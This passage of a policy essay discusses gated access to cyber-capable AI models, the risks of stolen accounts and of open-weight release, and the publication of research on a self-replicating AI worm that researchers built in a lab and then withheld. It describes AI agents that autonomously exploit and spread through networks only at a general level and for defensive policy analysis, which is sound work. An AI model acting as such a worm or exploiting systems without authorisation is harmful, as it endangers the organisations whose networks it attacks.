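A head start of six months to a year seems plausible on this evidence. That would be long enough for a browser maker with plenty of engineers to fix its browser, but probably too short for a hospital that replaces its equipment every ten years.

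### Who is left out

All of Glasswing's named launch partners were based in the United States. The June expansion reached other countries, but according to the Korean summary, only some American organisations had access to Mythos 5.1 until the October changes. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that vetting protects companies that can afford expensive contracts, but not the independent maintainers of the software those companies depend on.

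This objection was stronger in April than it is now. Anthropic lets individuals, including open-source maintainers and independent researchers, apply for its lowest tier, and it scans open-source projects for free. Its August announcement, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, included a $35 million fund for securing open-source software. Prices have fallen too. Mythos Preview cost partners $25 per million input tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) and $125 per million output tokens, while Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40. GPT-6 Cyber is much more expensive than Mythos 5.2, at $20 and $100.

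Organisations without access still benefit when somebody else repairs the software they use. A school in Malawi gets the same Firefox updates as a bank in New York. But organisations get no such help with software that only they use. If a finance ministry runs a tax system that a local contractor wrote 15 years ago, no Glasswing partner will examine it, but an attacker's agent might. The ministry would need both access to a model and somebody who could act on its findings.

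The rules can also exclude organisations that face legal limits on sharing data. Both companies' programmes may require users to let the AI company store their data, which a hospital may be legally unable to do. Anthropic has suggested that organisations with such restrictions set up a separate workspace where Anthropic can keep records. That works for testing software, but not for analysing logs that contain patients' names.

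Anthropic itself expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need these abilities, so a programme for a few hundred partners cannot meet that need in the long term.

### Who decides who is a defender?

Tech Jack Solutions, a consultancy, complained in April that Anthropic had not published how it selected Glasswing's partners, and that outsiders therefore could not tell whether the programme aimed at broad protection. Anthropic has since explained its reasoning in general terms, but any company it turned down in April had no published standard to appeal to.

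OpenAI has objected to this kind of selection in principle, writing in April that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It prefers objective criteria, such as proof of identity, and wants to automate the checks over time. Such criteria are fairer to unknown researchers than a list of partners, but they are also easier to satisfy dishonestly, because verifying someone's identity does not reveal their intentions. In practice, OpenAI becomes more selective as its models become more dangerous. For example, it chose a small group of customers for GPT-6 Cyber.

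Governments could decide instead, and they have more legitimacy than a company. But their intelligence agencies want to exploit software flaws, and some governments would deny access to political opponents or foreigners. A better immediate step would be for companies to publish their criteria, report how many applicants they reject and from which countries, and let an outside body hear appeals. Outsiders already check some of the companies' other judgements. For example, OpenAI gave government testers in the United States and Britain access to GPT-5.4-Cyber to evaluate its abilities and safeguards.

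### Stolen accounts

An attacker who cannot pass the vetting may try to steal an approved account, and wider access makes a theft more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each approved account independently has a 1% chance of being stolen each year. With 50 accounts, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 39% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). With 5,000 accounts, the companies should expect about 50 thefts a year.

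Even very careful organisations lose dangerous tools. WannaCry used an exploit from the US National Security Agency, which had kept it secret until the Shadow Brokers obtained and published it. A stolen account does less lasting damage than a stolen exploit, because the AI company can close the account. But the company has to notice the theft first, and a thief's requests may look exactly like penetration testing.

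This is why both companies want to see what approved users do. OpenAI may limit access for customers who do not let it keep any records, and for those who reach its models through another company's platform, where it knows less about the user. Anthropic does not offer its highest tier through other companies' platforms. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes a bargain in which security specialists accept closer surveillance in return for models without their usual filters.

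The surveillance could also create a valuable target for thieves, because the retained records could include unfixed flaws in hundreds of companies' software and detailed descriptions of their networks. Anthropic and OpenAI should therefore keep the records only as long as they need them to investigate misuse, and protect them at least as well as they protect the models.

### If open-weight models catch up

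None of these controls works on a model that people run themselves. OpenAI acknowledged in February that many cyber-capable models, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available, and gave this as a reason to equip defenders first.

Supporters of open-weight models reply that openness solves several of the problems above. The finance ministry could use such a model without asking an American company for permission, and the hospital could keep its records on its own systems. Researchers could examine the model themselves instead of relying on the developer's account. Openness also prevents two or three companies from controlling who can defend themselves, which would matter a lot if these models become as important to security as expected.

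The main argument against release is that the developer cannot reverse it if the model proves more dangerous than expected. If the model were closed, the developer could still add filters or withdraw it.

Whether to release a model openly depends largely on what it adds to what attackers can already do. If three equally capable models are freely available, releasing a fourth does little harm, and keeping it closed mainly inconveniences defenders. Releasing the first open-weight model at a new level of capability could do more harm. In July 2024 the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency recommended monitoring open-weight models instead of restricting them, because it lacked evidence that they added enough risk to justify restrictions. That was reasonable then, but models have since become far better at exploiting software, so the conclusion needs rechecking for each major advance.

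Developers of open-weight models could also stage their releases. They could give a new model to software makers and infrastructure operators for a few months, measure what it finds, and publish the weights once the most important patches are out. The developer would lose some commercial advantage by waiting, and competitors might not wait. Unlike permanent restriction, a staged release would still let everyone have the model eventually.

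### Publishing research on a worm

Guan and colleagues withheld their laboratory worm's code, the structure of its reasoning and details of the tools it used. They published its general design, the test network and the results, and put their discussion of the worm's dangers before the paper's introduction.

Before releasing the paper, the researchers consulted several university offices and disclosed the threat to parts of the Canadian government. These discussions influenced their isolation measures and what they published. They plan to let vetted researchers apply for the code under a usage agreement, and to make the test environment public when the paper is formally published. The researchers themselves made the final judgement that publication would do more good than harm. Consulting the university was sensible, but it is not an entirely independent check because a university has an interest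 in well-publicised research.

The first argument for publishing is that defenders cannot prepare for a threat they do not believe in. A week-long experiment with published success rates is much harder to dismiss than a vague warning about AI worms, and it shows defenders what to look for. Secrecy also might not have delayed attackers for long, since Air and colleagues had published their own self-replicating agents a month earlier.

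Withholding the code is also well justified. Researchers who find an ordinary flaw usually keep it secret until the software's maker has had time to fix it. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally allows 90 days. Publishing the details does limited harm once most people have installed the patch. But the Toronto worm uses whatever weaknesses it finds, so nobody can patch its method, and there is no obvious date when releasing the code would become safe.

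The withheld parts are probably the most useful to an attacker. Anyone can download a small open-weight model, but Guan and colleagues attribute much of their success to the software around it, which supplied information that such a model lacks. Redacting that software therefore hinders attackers more than removing a few names would have. Redaction will matter less as models improve, because a stronger model needs less help.

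Vetted access to redacted research can be difficult to arrange. In December 2011 a US advisory board asked two teams that had made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets to leave their full methods out of their papers. Qualified scientists would be able to request the methods instead. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting concluded that no workable system for sharing the methods could be ready soon. The board changed its advice in March 2012 after seeing revised papers, and journals published both studies. Researchers who intend to redact a paper should therefore set up the access process before they publish it.

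### What outsiders can still check

Readers can find the error in the headline exploitation rate by checking the paper's numbers for consistency. Once the test environment is public, other researchers can see whether its weaknesses resemble those of a real company, add the missing defences and try their own agents against it.

They cannot determine from this how much the hidden software contributed. It may have contained guidance that happened to suit these 33 machines. The post-training flaws make that less likely, but only three machines had them.

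An independent team could settle much of this by running the worm, under the same isolation, on a network its creators had never seen. Publishing only the success rates would avoid releasing anything dangerous. The team should include people with no connection to the university, and the university should let them publish the results even if they are disappointing.

### The case for open attack tools

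Developers of offensive security tools have often made the opposite choice and released everything. In 1995 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema published SATAN, a free program that searched networks for known weaknesses. Critics predicted a wave of break-ins, which did not happen. Farmer and Venema believed that intruders already knew about these weaknesses and administrators did not.

Mimikatz is a harder case. In 2011 the French programmer Benjamin Delpy told Microsoft about a weakness in how Windows handled passwords. Microsoft did not consider it a serious flaw, because an attacker would already need control of the machine. Delpy released Mimikatz to demonstrate the weakness, and Microsoft changed the default setting in a later version of Windows. Security testers, criminals and spies have all used Mimikatz since then, and code based on it helped the NotPetya malware spread in 2017.

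The argument for publishing attack tools is strong when a public demonstration gets something fixed. Open tools also let a small company test its defences without buying a commercial product, and students can learn from the code. A defender who has never seen an attack tool will find it harder to recognise one. If researchers stopped publishing, well-funded attackers would still write their own tools in private, and the change would most hurt the defenders with the least money.

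Attackers also benefit from open-source attack tools. In 2020 Paul Litvak of Intezer mapped the use of these tools and found them among both criminals and state-backed groups. But attackers rarely adopted tools that took a lot of understanding to use, even when the benefits were obvious. Litvak suggested that authors make their tools more complicated or build in distinctive features that defenders could recognise.

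AI agents weaken the first of those protections because they can work out how to use a complicated tool for somebody who can't. Publishing an automated framework such as ARTEX, which kept spreading after its developer withdrew it, also brings less benefit than publishing Mimikatz did, because it does not expose one neglected weakness that a software maker can then repair. It does help small companies that could never afford a human penetration tester, but they could get most of that benefit from a hosted service that checks who owns the target before it starts. An author who publishes the complete framework cannot limit it to people testing their own systems.
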